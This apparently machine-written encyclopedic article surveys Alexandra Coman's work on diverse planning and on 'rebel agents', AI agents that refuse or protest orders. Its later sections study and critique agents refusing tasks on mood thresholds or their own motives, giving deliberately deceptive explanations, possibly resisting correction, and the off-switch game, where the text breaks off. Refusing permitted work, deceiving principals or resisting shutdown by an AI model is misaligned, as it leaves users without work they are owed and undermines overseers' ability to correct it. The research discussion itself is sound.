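# Alexandra Coman: from diverse planning to AI rebel agents

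## Coman's career and her doctoral work on diverse plans

Alexandra Coman is a computer scientist who studies automated planning and the behaviour of AI agents. For her doctorate, she built programs that return several different solutions to one problem. Afterwards, she and Héctor Muñoz-Avila introduced the "rebel agent", an AI agent that can object to or refuse what others ask of it. She developed the idea further with David Aha.

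Coman wrote her doctorate at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania under Muñoz-Avila, whom the university lists as a professor of computer science and engineering. She summarised the thesis for a doctoral consortium in *Solution Diversity in Planning* (Coman, 2012), before the final year of her studies, so she probably received the degree in about 2013. A 2015 paper lists her at Ohio Northern University. By 2017 she had moved to the US Naval Research Laboratory, which had funded part of her doctoral research. Aha and Coman's *The AI Rebellion* lists her as a National Research Council postdoctoral fellow there.

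Her next employer was probably the bank Capital One. Patent Leaderboard's *Alexandra Coman*, an inventor page with data to September 2025, lists eleven Capital One patents that name an Alexandra Coman as an inventor. The patents cover conversational software, which is close enough to her research to make a match likely, but the page does not identify the inventor any further. None of these records gives the dates when any post began or ended, or the title and filing date of her dissertation.

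### Plans, stored cases and goals

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal, and a list of available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. A planner is a program that searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions leading from the starting state to a state in which the goal holds. For example, if the goal is to move a parcel from a depot to a shop, one plan is to drive the truck to the depot, load the parcel, drive to the shop and unload it.

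A planner can work this out from scratch, which requires a complete description of the actions. The alternative is case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving the stored solution of a similar old one and adapting it, much as a dispatcher might reuse last week's delivery round with two addresses changed. When the solutions are plans, the method is called case-based planning, and it depends on a good library of past cases.

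In both methods from the doctoral work, the goal comes from outside the program and stays fixed, and only the way of reaching it varies. Coman's later work deals with goal reasoning, an agent's ability to assess and change its own goals while it acts.

### Why several plans, and how different they are

Most planners return one plan, typically a short or low-cost one. This serves the user well if the planner has been given all of the user's preferences, but often it has not. A traveller may not have told the program about strong views on price or changing trains, for example, so a handful of different itineraries is more useful than one that is best by the wrong standard. Diverse plans are also useful to a security analyst who wants to see several ways into a network, a military planner who may want a defensive option next to an offensive one, or a game designer who may want computer-controlled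 enemies that do not all fight alike.

Five near-copies of one plan would help none of these people, so the planner needs a measure of difference. Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, started from a plan distance D, a number saying how dissimilar two plans are. Their basic version is a count:

D(π, π′) = actions in π but not in π′ + actions in π′ but not in π

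They took the count from Fox and colleagues, who had used it in 2006 for the opposite purpose, to keep a repaired plan close to the original. The diversity of a set of plans Π is then the average distance between its pairs:

Div(Π) = (sum of D over all pairs in Π) ÷ (|Π| × (|Π| − 1) / 2)

The divisor is simply the number of pairs. A second formula gives the diversity of a single plan relative to a set, which is its average distance from the plans already in the set:

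RelDiv(π, Π) = (sum of D(π, π′) over every π′ in Π) ÷ |Π|

A raw count grows with the length of the plans, so many researchers scale it to lie between 0 and 1. In *Bounding Quality in Diverse Planning* (2022), Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea divide the number of actions two plans share by the number that occur in either, and subtract the result from 1. In an invented example, three plans have the actions {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {e, f}. The first two share two actions out of four, so their distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The third shares no actions with either, so its distance from each is 1. The diversity of the set is the average distance, (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.83. With the raw count of the 2011 paper, the distances are 2, 5 and 5, and the diversity is 4.

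A most diverse set of plans may not exist. Coman and Muñoz-Avila give the example of a truck that drives back and forth between two places before making its delivery. Every extra trip adds actions that the other plan lacks, so the distance between the two plans can grow without limit while the delivery stays the same. They therefore chose a weaker problem, in which the planner takes distance into account but does not guarantee a maximum.

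### When different plans are the same

The truck example also shows that counting actions can miss what matters. Coman and Muñoz-Avila call a distance based on such a count quantitative. It needs no knowledge of the domain and treats any two distinct actions as equally far apart. A qualitative distance uses knowledge of what the actions mean.

Coman and Muñoz-Avila (2011), in *Qualitative vs. Quantitative Plan Diversity in Case-Based Planning*, illustrate the difference with three battle plans for a strategy game. Plan 1 moves two soldiers and a mage, then attacks a location with a third soldier. Plan 2 is a single attack on the same location by one of the other soldiers. Plan 3 repeats the three moves of Plan 1 but attacks with an archer. Measured by shared actions, Plan 2 is as far from Plan 1 as possible because they have none in common, while Plan 3 is close because it shares three of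 its four actions with Plan 1. A player would probably say the reverse. Plans 1 and 2 both send a soldier to the same spot, and the moves beforehand may matter little. An archer fights at long range, is weak up close, and loses the player a different number of points when killed. A distance based only on the type of attacking unit puts Plan 2 at zero from Plan 1 and Plan 3 at the maximum.

Karen Myers and Thomas Lee had already generated qualitatively different plans in 1999, but their method needed a "metatheory", a second description of the whole domain in terms of high-level attributes. Coman and Muñoz-Avila instead put the knowledge only in the distance function. If a user cares about ticket prices, the function has to include them and can ignore everything else. Another user can have a different function for the same domain. This reduces the work of describing a domain, but someone still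 has to decide which features matter.

### Building the set one plan at a time

The 2011 planner, which Coman and Muñoz-Avila built on an existing program called FF, works greedily. It makes the first plan in the ordinary way, then finds each later plan with a modified search that rewards distance from the plans it has already found.

FF builds a plan step by step. At each step it lists the possible next actions and estimates how much work would remain after each one. To get the estimate it solves an easier version of the problem in which actions have no negative effects (a truck that drives away is also still where it was). The number of actions in that easy solution is the score, and FF prefers a low one. The modified search keeps this estimate, written h_PL, and adds a second term:

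h_mixed = (1 − α) × h_diversity − α × h_PL

Here h_diversity is the relative diversity of the plan under construction. Since the plan is unfinished, the program completes it provisionally with the easy solution and measures how much the result differs from the earlier plans. It then picks the action with the highest h_mixed. The weight α sets how much diversity counts relative to reaching the goal.

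In an invented example, one candidate action leaves an estimated 5 steps and has an average distance of 10, while another leaves an estimated 6 steps and has an average distance of 16. With α at 0.8, the scores are −2 and −1.6, so the planner takes the longer, more unusual route. With α at 0.9, the scores are −3.5 and −3.8, so it takes the shorter one.

The idea of trading relevance against diversity came from case-based reasoning, where Barry Smyth and Paul McClave used it in 2001 to retrieve cases that were relevant to a problem but not all alike. Coman and Muñoz-Avila's case-based planner is closer to that original method. It scores each stored case by how similar its problem is to the new one and how different its plan is from those already retrieved, then adapts the highest-scoring cases.

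### The experiments at Lehigh

The work began in 2010 with case-based planning and used only a quantitative measure of distance. Coman and Muñoz-Avila compared choosing varied cases by their initial states with choosing them by the actions in their plans. They argued that variety is useful only if it extends to the actions. They tested this by running the plans in Wargus, a real-time strategy game, and observing the results. They wrote that other research on diverse planning had examined only the plans themselves.

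The 2011 study of planning from scratch used three standard test domains (DriverLog, Depots and Rovers) as well as Wargus. It compared the diversity-seeking planner with a version of FF that picked its next state at random with a probability of 1, 20 or 30 per cent. In the standard domains, with four plans to a set and α at 0.8, the diversity-seeking planner produced more diverse sets in most instances, in comparable time. More randomness made FF's plans more diverse but also made it fail more often, and at 30 per cent it never solved the last two DriverLog problems. This part of the evidence is fairly weak, because Coman and Muñoz-Avila used the same action count to guide the search and to grade the results. They anticipated this objection, arguing that the search used only estimates of the plans, whereas the grading used the finished ones.

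A more independent test used Wargus. With α now set to 0.55, the planner produced sets of four plans for five game problems, and each plan was used in four games against the built-in opponent. The table gives the number of distinct scores among the four plans in each set.

| Game problem | Qualitative distance | Action count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 3 |
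| 4 | 3 in every set | 2 in every set |
| 5 | 3 in every set | 2 in every set |

The randomised planner's plans had two distinct scores in only two sets and one score in each of the others. Coman and Muñoz-Avila also noticed that the action count led the planner to add actions that increased the distance without helping to reach the goal. Plans generated with the qualitative distance were shorter on average, and for each problem some of them scored at least as well as any plan from the other methods.

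The case-based study of the same year was larger. Its library held 100 cases, and each unit in a stored plan stood for a whole army in the new battle. The qualitative distance was now graded, so that attacks by a peasant and by a mage were 0.90 apart, while attacks by a soldier and by an archer were 0.50 apart. The study used five problems on each of two maps, with five sets of four plans for each problem on each map, or 50 sets in all. Every plan ran five times. Game scores varied significantly more under the qualitative distance on every problem on both maps, at the 95 per cent level. Game length, a secondary measure, varied significantly more on four of the five problems on each map.

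The distance in these experiments was based on the type of attacking unit, and the type of unit lost directly affects the score. Coman and Muñoz-Avila acknowledge that they chose this distance because it would produce variety that is easy to measure. The experiments therefore show that a planner can produce variety in a feature the user has chosen, but not that a qualitative distance is better regardless of which feature it uses. A badly chosen one could presumably do worse than counting.

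In 2012, Coman extended the method to problems in which an action can have several possible outcomes. The solution to such a problem is a policy, which assigns actions to states, and she reported that her program DivNDP found highly diverse policies without making them unreasonably large. In other work that year, she and Muñoz-Avila placed her two approaches, adapting old plans and planning from scratch, in one conceptual framework. They tested both on the strategy game, comparing their speed and the diversity of their results. The approaches involve a trade-off because adapting old plans requires a library of past episodes, while planning from scratch requires a complete model of the actions.

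### Criticism and later use

The most detailed criticism came from Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014), in *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*. They objected that planners like Coman's use the same metric to guide the search and to evaluate it. They also found that average distance, whether raw or scaled, hides what a set contains and offers no way to compare the sets that two planners produce. For example, adding three useless actions to the plan {a, b, c} produces a plan at a raw distance of 3 from the original, while the real alternative {a, b, d} is at a distance of only 2. With scaling, both distances are 0.5, so the metric still doesn't favor the real alternative.

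Roberts and colleagues proposed three additional measures. Uniqueness discounts plans that are padded or reordered copies of others, and overlap counts the plans that two sets have in common. Parsimony compares the length of a plan with the shortest working plan that can be made from its actions. They then rebuilt Coman and Muñoz-Avila's method inside a newer planner and used it to generate up to 1,000 plans per problem. In the Depot domain, it produced 1,848 plans, of which 54 were unique, while another planner, LPG-d, produced 18,038, of which 17,991 were unique. In Transport, 4,356 of the rebuilt method's 11,519 plans were unique.

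The gap is striking, but the comparison is an imperfect test of the original method. LPG-d discards duplicates as it searches, and the rebuilt method did not. In the Lehigh experiments, the planner had to produce four plans, not a thousand. Roberts and colleagues also set α at 0.7 and described this as the original value, whereas the 2011 paper on planning from scratch reports 0.8 and 0.55. They measured the distance of the unfinished plan instead of its provisional completion. The rebuilt method did better on parsimony, averaging 0.93 in Depot against 0.53 for LPG-d, so many of LPG-d's unique plans contained unnecessary actions. The more lasting objection to the original method is that nothing keeps the two terms of h_mixed on the same scale, so one can swamp the other whatever the value of α. Roberts and colleagues added that the method performs well in its original setting, where the distance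 measure includes domain knowledge.

Later planners applied the diversity metric after the search instead of during it. In *Reshaping Diverse Planning* (2020), Michael Katz and Shirin Sohrabi had an ordinary planner find a plan, changed the problem to forbid that plan, and repeated. They then selected a varied subset, using whichever metric the user wanted. In 2022 Katz and colleagues still described the action-based distance as the most popular one and cited Coman and Muñoz-Avila among its sources. But they judge a set by its *closest* pair, while the 2011 formula averages over all pairs. In the invented example above, this lowers the diversity from 0.83 to 0.5. The stricter rule has the clear advantage of detecting duplicates, since two identical plans and one very different plan have an average distance of 0.67 but a minimum of zero.

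The plain count is also still used for measurement. *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs* (2025) uses it to measure how similar two action sequences are, alongside a second measure that accounts for the order of the actions.

Mustafa Abdelwahed and colleagues at the University of St Andrews want to replace distances altogether. *Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa et al., 2024) cites the 2011 work for the difficulty of combining everything a user cares about into one number. Even if the user succeeds, they argue, the number cannot explain why two plans differ. In their approach, the user names some features, such as how many rovers a plan uses and in what order they collect samples. Each combination of values is a "behaviour", and the diversity of a set is the number of behaviours it contains. In one of their examples, an action-based metric ranks the wrong set higher, giving 0.81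 to a set with two behaviours and 0.55 to a set with three.

That example counts against quantitative distances, but much less against qualitative ones. A qualitative distance in Coman and Muñoz-Avila's sense could be 1 for two plans with different behaviours and 0 for two plans with the same behaviour. The average distance would then be 0.67 for the first set and 1 for the second, which is the ranking Abdelwahed and colleagues want. Their point about explanation still holds, because a user can learn more from a list of behaviours than from an average of 0.67.

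The behaviour approach has since spread to new settings. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) describes behaviours in a logic of sequences and applies the method to planning with simulators, forbidding each behaviour once a plan shows it. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) likewise maximises the number of distinct behaviours. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) applied diverse planning to scenario planning, in which analysts prepare an organisation for several possible futures without trying to predict which will occur. Its survey of earlier diverse planners does not name Coman. Two scenarios count as different only if they end with different values for the factors the analyst has chosen, such as whether an oil cartel holds together and whether a region is at war. Two chains of events with no action in common can thus count as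 one future, much as two battle plans with no action in common counted as one attack in 2011. A person still chooses what matters, but now lists it as factors instead of writing a distance function.

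## The first rebel agents: game characters with their own motives

In the summary of her doctoral work, Coman noted that different plans for one problem can reflect different priorities, such as caution or a willingness to explore. In a computer game, those priorities look like personality traits. *Plan-Based Character Diversity* (Coman and Muñoz-Avila, 2012) applied this idea to non-player characters, which the computer controls. The method reused stored plans to make characters with the same choices behave differently, which simulated different personalities. Suppose two guards each have to fetch a key from a cave. If one plans to fight the bear at the entrance and the other plans to look for a back way in, a player will probably see the first as brave and the second as timid.

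Coman and Muñoz-Avila next turned to finite state machines, which game developers often write by hand for each character. A finite state machine is a set of modes, such as patrolling and chasing, with rules for switching between them. In *Automated Generation of Diverse NPC-Controlling FSMs Using Nondeterministic Planning Techniques* (2013), they generated varied sets of these machines with DivNDP, the program Coman had built for problems with uncertain outcomes.

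In both methods the variety comes from the plans. The timid guard has no built-in fear of bears, and would presumably attack if the program gave it the other plan. Some later researchers modelled personality traits directly. *A Plan-Based Personality Model for Story Characters* (Shirvani and Ware, 2019), for example, used the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology. Coman and Muñoz-Avila instead gave the character motives that could conflict with its orders.

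### Why a character would refuse

They introduced the term "rebel agent" in a paper for a September 2014 workshop in Cork, part of the 22nd International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning, whose workshop proceedings Leake and Lieber (2014) edited. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) says the aim was to have game characters respond more sensibly to a player's commands. It gives the example of a player who orders a character to steal an item, although the character is "lawful good", a moral outlook in *Dungeons & Dragons*. The 2014 paper used a drama manager, a program that directs an interactive story, to assess whether the command conflicted with the character's motives.

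The argument for letting characters refuse orders is that it makes them more believable. A lawful character would no longer seem to have principles if it stole on command, and refusing shows the player that those principles affect its behaviour. Aha and Coman compare this to an actor arguing with the director about how a character develops. They also suggest that an agent which asserts itself convincingly encourages people to treat it as rational, with beliefs and desires, and they cite experiments in which people did better on joint tasks when they treated an AI partner this way. This finding supports refusal only indirectly, because it concerns how people treat the partner, not refusal itself. A character that refuses for no visible reason could just as easily look broken.

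Coman and Muñoz-Avila called the conflict that leads to refusal a motivation discrepancy, meaning a mismatch between a character's motivation and its assigned goal or course of action. They built on goal-driven autonomy, a form of goal reasoning in which a discrepancy is instead an unexpected state of the world. *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy*, by Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, describes agents that recognise such a state, explain it, and form and manage goals in response.

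A motivation discrepancy differs from an ordinary planning failure because it can arise even when the plan would work. If a delivery robot finds that a bridge on its route has closed, its plan has failed, but it still has the delivery as its goal, and another route would solve the problem. If the parcel contains stolen goods and the robot has a motive against helping thieves, no other route will help, because the conflict is with the goal itself. If the robot objects only to driving across someone's garden, the conflict is with the course of action, and a detour is enough. In the early work, an agent with a sufficiently intense discrepancy could replace the assigned goal with a new one that protected its motives.

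### The eBotworks design

In 2015, Coman and Muñoz-Avila worked with Kellen Gillespie of Knexus Research Corporation on a prototype for eBotworks, a simulator in which software agents move around a scene and take typed commands. Until then its agents had mostly found paths and avoided obstacles, and they perceived everything around them accurately, so they had no basis for a personal reaction. At a workshop in Atlanta that May, the three researchers proposed changes to the agents' perception. The workshop's papers appear in *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). In September they added a memory, in a paper for *The Twenty-Third International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning (ICCBR 2015) Workshop Proceedings*, edited by Kendall-Morwick (2015).

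The memory is a library of cases, each pairing a scene with an emotion. The scene can be a whole view or a single object, and the emotion can be a single word, such as "joy", or a mixture of emotions at different strengths. When the agent perceives something new, the program looks for a similar stored scene and retrieves its emotion.

An earlier system, which Gomes, Martinho and Paiva built in 2011, retrieved memories by map coordinates. Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila objected that people respond to the sights, sounds and smells of a place, not its coordinates, so a place that has changed beyond recognition should no longer bring back the memory.

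But scenes are much harder to compare than coordinates. The proposed solution was to store each scene as a hierarchy, with the whole view at the top and its parts below. A driving course, for example, contains traffic cones, and each cone has a colour. The program can then look for similarities between whole scenes or between details. To simplify, it could treat a scene as a collection of objects and ignore their arrangement.

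The agent starts with the whole scene when its mood is neutral or positive, and concentrates on details when its mood is negative. This rule comes from psychological research that links happiness to seeing the whole and stress or sadness to seeing the parts. Coman and colleagues acknowledged that the rule simplifies the evidence, since not everyone starts with the whole and strong motivation can also narrow attention, but they wanted believable behaviour rather than an accurate model of the mind.

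These parts form a loop. A memory changes the mood, the mood changes what the agent notices, and what it notices determines which memory comes next. If the negative emotion becomes strong enough to reach a "rebellion threshold", the agent refuses its task. The 2015 paper gives no value for this threshold, but Aha and Coman later illustrated the idea with a line of code that triggers rebellion when discontent exceeds 5.

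### The box and the traffic cones

Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila worked through three scenarios on the same map. In each, a user sends the agent to a target location, and on the way it passes a box and then a driving course lined with traffic cones.

In the first scenario, the agent has no memories of the box, so its mood stays neutral. It perceives the driving course as a whole, and since it "enjoys" such courses, its mood becomes slightly positive. It continues to the target.

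In the second, the box has happy associations. The agent's mood is already positive when it reaches the course, which it again perceives as a whole. It continues as before.

In the third, the box has unhappy associations, and the agent's mood turns negative. When the agent reaches the cones, it largely ignores the course and focuses on their colour, which is similar to the box's. This reminds the agent of something bad, such as a collision. Its mood becomes negative enough to reach the threshold, and the agent rebels.

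The cones and the order are the same in all three scenarios. Only the memory attached to the box differs, and it changes which features of the next scene the agent compares with its past.

To avoid building a full model of personality, Coman and colleagues proposed that users supply these emotions through the simulator's chat window. A user could click on the box and type "sad", and the agent would store the object and the emotion as a pair. Different users, or one user playing different roles, would produce agents with different "emotional baggage". The agent would also display messages about its mood and the objects in its focus, so that an observer could understand why it refused.

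The paper proposes a prototype but reports no experiment, so it provides no evidence that the program could match memories reliably in a cluttered scene or that players would find the agent's refusals believable. The scenarios also end at the moment of rebellion, without specifying the agent's new goal.

### Is a bad memory a good reason?

In the third scenario, the box lowered the agent's mood and the colour of the cones reminded it of the collision, which was enough to cross the threshold for refusal. This explains the refusal but does not necessarily justify it. The colour of the cones did not make the route more dangerous or the target less worth reaching, and the agent would have refused any other errand that took it past the same objects in the same mood.

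The design also doesn't meet the definition of a motivation discrepancy, which is a conflict between a motive and the assigned goal or course of action. In the scenario, the program adds up reactions to things along the way and checks whether the total is too high, without ever comparing a motive with the goal or course of action.

Memories are often good evidence, and case-based reasoning is meant to learn from past episodes. An agent that once crashed among traffic cones has some reason to avoid them. But a case in this design contains only a scene and an emotion, with no record of what happened or why, so the program cannot check whether the cause of the old collision is present again. If the emotion came from the chat window, there may have been no collision.

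This hardly matters for a character in a story. People do avoid a street because of something that once happened there, and an audience can understand such a refusal without agreeing with it. It matters much more for the other use that Coman and colleagues suggested, in which an agent rejects a command because it has information that its human partner lacks. That refusal is useful only if the information bears on the task, and the 2015 design doesn't test whether it does.

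### R-HTN: rules in place of moods

Muñoz-Avila returned to the problem in February 2026 with Aha and Paola Rizzo, of the Italian company Interagens. Their program, R-HTN, uses explicit rules called directives, such as "avoid any red zone", instead of moods or memories. Formally, a directive δ is a function that takes a state of the world and returns True if that state breaks the rule.

The "HTN" stands for hierarchical task network, a method of planning that breaks a large task into smaller ones until only single actions remain. For example, the task of reaching a distant cell on a grid becomes "move up one cell, then reach the distant cell". R-HTN plans and acts in alternation, so it can respond when the world changes. Before each action a, it runs two checks on the current state s:

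1. Is δ(s) True for any directive? If so, the agent is already breaking a rule.
2. If not, is δ(a(s)) True for any directive? Here a(s) is the predicted state after the action, so the agent is about to break a rule.

If both answers are no, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the program calls a repair procedure, which returns a changed list of tasks. In the grid example, the procedure considers the other moves that break no rule and picks the one that ends closest to the destination. If moving down would take the agent into a red zone, it might move left instead and plan again from there.

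Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. A compliant agent pursues its task and ignores the directives. A nonadaptive agent stops when it would break a directive and waits for a new command. An adaptive agent looks for another way to carry out the task. Unlike the adaptive agent, the earlier rebel agents responded to a discrepancy by forming a new goal.

The first test domain, O-RESCHU, was inspired by a simulator for studying how people control several drones at once. In earlier experiments by Gartenberg and colleagues, participants had often failed to reroute drones when airspace became restricted. In O-RESCHU, five drones fly to different destinations on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with ten red zones of 2 by 2 cells. The chance that a zone moves at each time step ranged from 0 to 50 per cent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each kind of agent at each setting.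 The table gives the averages per episode.

| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Rule violations | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 | 140 to 160 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 | Fewest of the three |
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 | About half the compliant total |

The adaptive drones missed some destinations, either because a red zone covered the destination or because the drone ran out of points on a detour.

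The second domain, MONSTER, is a game on the same grid, where a single character collects gold and monsters replace the red zones. The character and each monster start with 10 health points. When they meet, one of them, chosen at random, loses a point, and this repeats until one dies. The only directive is to avoid sharing a cell with a monster, which gives the adaptive character a cowardly personality. The compliant character died in more than half of the episodes. The other two never died, and the adaptive one collected the most gold.

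The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look, because the design of the test almost guarantees that the agents break no rules. They check every move in advance, and neither red zones nor monsters can appear on top of them. The scoring also favours detours. A drone loses 1 point for a normal step and 20 for a step into, within or out of a red zone. Entering and leaving a zone therefore uses 40 points, but each drone starts with only 38. Comparing the two agents that obey the directives is more informative. Neither breaks any rules, but the one that looks for another route reaches nearly twice as many destinations.

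Whether a detour counts as rebellion is also debatable. The drone still goes where the user sent it, by a route the user would probably have chosen if they had been paying full attention. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues concede that a planner could treat "avoid red zones" as an ordinary safety constraint. They think it would be a clearer case of rebellion if a drone concluded that it had to enter a red zone to avoid a crash, but they did not test this. The cowardly character comes closer to a real refusal, since it abandons its assignment when a monster is standing on the gold.

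Unlike the agent in the third eBotworks scenario, an R-HTN agent refuses because of a specific rule, which a person can inspect and dispute. But the agent can't judge whether the rule is good. A person has to write the directives and a separate repair procedure for each domain. If a situation violates two directives at once, the program picks one arbitrarily. It also checks only one action ahead. That was enough in these tests because there was always a gap between the red zones, but elsewhere it could leave an agent trapped where it cannot turn back. Directives can only be true or false, so an agent cannot accept a route with, say, a 95 per cent chance of staying safe. The agent also can't yet explain its refusal to the user or let the user overrule it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave both to future work.

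## A general account of AI refusal at the Naval Research Laboratory

At the Naval Research Laboratory, Coman and David Aha extended the idea of a rebel agent from game characters to AI agents in general. The original agent could refuse a goal or plan that conflicted with its own motivation. In *The AI Rebellion* (2017), Aha and Coman added that a rebel agent can challenge the attitudes or behaviour of others, even if nobody has given it an order. They call the person or program it rebels against the Interactor, which may be a commander, an operator or just a teammate.

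"Rebellion" is their umbrella term for reluctance, protest, refusal and similar attitudes. A rebel agent normally cooperates with the Interactor and shares some or all of its goals. Some earlier designs fit this definition. Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas had built a hand-held tool for laying coloured tiles that refuses to release a tile in the wrong place. Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton had proposed agents that, when departing from expected behaviour, work out whether to tell a person. The broad definition makes it easier to show that rebellion is useful, because a robot that gives a warning counts as a rebel. But the benefits of warnings don't show that an agent should be able to refuse an order.

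### Types and stages of rebellion

The framework classifies rebellion along three dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Expression | Explicit: the agent openly objects or refuses. Implicit: it expresses a different view without refusing or criticising anything directly. |
| Focus | Inward-oriented: the dispute is about the agent's own behaviour. Outward-oriented: it is about the Interactor's behaviour. |
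| Initiation | Reactive: the Interactor starts the exchange, for example with a request. Proactive: the agent starts it. |

Aha and Coman call inward-oriented rebellion "non-compliance" when it is reactive and "non-conformity" when it is proactive. They illustrate the framework with seven episodes in the life of Cara, who seems to be a person until her name turns out to stand for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent".

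As a student, Cara takes part in a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment and gives the answer she believes is correct, although the majority has given a wrong one. This is implicit non-conformity because she does not refuse anything or criticise anyone.

As an engineer, Cara refuses to continue working on a project unless her supervisor delays the release to fix a flaw that could endanger users. Her refusal is explicit, and Aha and Coman classify it as proactive because she raises the problem herself. Its focus is less clear, because she withholds her own work, which is inward-oriented, to change her supervisor's decision, which is outward-oriented. The framework has no mixed category, although the combination is probably what makes her refusal effective.

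In another episode, Cara refuses a task that would put too much strain on her teammates. Her refusal passes through the framework's four stages:

1. Pre-rebellion: the agent observes changes that matter to its motivation. Cara learns over a long collaboration how much her teammates can handle.
2. Rebellion deliberation: the agent decides whether to start rebelling, or whether to stop. Cara asks herself if her teammates are under too much strain for another task.
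3. Rebellion execution: something triggers the rebellion, and the agent expresses it in words, gestures or actions. Cara turns the task down.
4. Post-rebellion: the agent responds to the Interactor's reaction. It may repeat its objection or drop it, and it may try to repair any damage to trust.

Two kinds of factor affect the agent's deliberation. Motivating factors, here concern for the team, drive the agent to rebel. Supporting factors, such as efficacy (the expectation that a refusal will have the desired effect), help determine whether and how it does so. Emotion can be either kind of factor. Aha and Coman ask whether a threshold, a single event or a set of conditions should trigger rebellion, but they don't choose between these or give a method for weighing the factors.

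### The case for refusal

The argument from safety starts from the premise that agents and Interactors often have different information, which Aha and Coman see as the usual cause of rebellion. A person can therefore give an order without realising that it is dangerous. If the agent can see the danger, it should object or refuse.

The person may also know something that the agent does not. In 2015, Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz described a robot that refuses to walk off a ledge until a person promises to catch it. Both the order and the refusal were reasonable. Aha and Coman partly meet this objection by assuming that the agent will explain itself and negotiate where possible. But if the explanation persuades the person to change the order, the benefit comes from the warning rather than from the power to refuse. That power adds safety only when the person cannot react in time, or hears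 the warning and wrongly dismisses it.

The premise of the argument from ethics is that all members of a mixed team, human or artificial, should uphold ethical behaviour and resist actions that undermine it. The example of the engineer makes this persuasive, but in that story the flaw is known to be real. A supervisor who receives such a refusal can't be sure of that and needs to know how often the agent is wrong. Suppose an agent reviews 1,000 releases, of which 10 are dangerous. If it stops nine of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the safe ones, about 50 of its 59 refusals are mistaken. Using the agent may still be worthwhile if delays do little harm and the flaws are deadly, but the premise alone doesn't establish that.

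Aha and Coman argue that lasting teams need solidarity and trust, and that preserving them sometimes requires refusing a teammate, or refusing an outsider on the team's behalf. They suggest that people may trust Cara's expertise more after she holds up the release, but concede that rebellion strains trust and can reduce it. Their evidence that trust may increase is the story, not an experiment with people and machines.

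### Who sets the motives

An AI agent's motives ultimately come from its design, so an agent that refuses a user's order may be obeying its developer. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, accepts this but argues that the refusal is still disobedience from the user's point of view. That seems right, but it means rebellion can transfer power from the user to the developer. If the developer has written a bad rule, the agent will refuse good orders as firmly as harmful ones.

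The damage this does depends on whether people can still correct the agent. An agent that objects or withholds its work is merely protesting as long as people can change its instructions, give the job to someone else or switch it off. If it tries to stop them from doing so, it is resisting correction. Aha and Coman's three dimensions don't capture this difference. An engineer who stops work and one who also locks her colleagues out of the release system would both count as explicit, proactive rebels. The framework lets an agent maintain its objection in the post-rebellion stage, but it doesn't specify who makes the final decision.

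### Social awareness and counternarratives

Coman and Aha presented a related paper, *Social Attitudes of AI Rebellion*, with Benjamin Johnson and Gordon Briggs at a workshop in San Francisco on 4 February 2017. As its title indicates, it emphasized the social side of rebellion. Briggs had already worked on the practical side with Scheutz. Their procedure has a robot check whether it knows how to do a task, is physically able to do it, can do it now, is obliged to do it, and would break any norm by doing it.

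Coman and Aha (2018), in *AI Rebel Agents*, developed the framework for a wider readership in *AI Magazine*. They added two purposes for rebellion, executing tasks correctly and supporting diverse points of view. They also added inhibiting factors, which count against rebelling, to the deliberation stage. The paper explored two abilities that a rebel agent might need, social awareness and counternarrative intelligence.

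The 2017 framework already depended on social awareness. Cara has to notice the strain on her teammates, and an agent may have to judge whether the Interactor is in a state to listen. Counternarrative intelligence is an agent's skill at giving a different account of a situation to voice or defend its rebellion. Coman and Aha write that the agent may do this "either sincerely or deceptively". For example, a supervisor may describe a release as on schedule with one minor defect, while Cara describes it as a product that will injure someone. Her account is sincere if it gives her real reason. A delivery robot's account would be deceptive if it blamed a low battery for refusing an errand it objects to.

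Deceptive explanations undermine the case for refusal, because that case relies on explanations letting people check whether the agent is right. An agent that gives weight to efficacy even has a reason to choose the most persuasive explanation over the true one.

In the 2017 paper, Coman and Aha acknowledge that emotional contagion could spread rebellion from one agent to others, and that an AI agent protesting on behalf of its own group could be problematic. They suggest that the agent might instead support the rights of a human minority. It would then not be siding with machines against people, but someone would still have to decide which group it should support.

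### The off-switch game

The programme of AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017) lists the talk on rebellion in the first session and a talk on the off switch around noon. The off-switch talk covered the opposite side of the same problem, which is when a robot would let a person stop it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once and bypass the human, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. It can also announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

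Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U.

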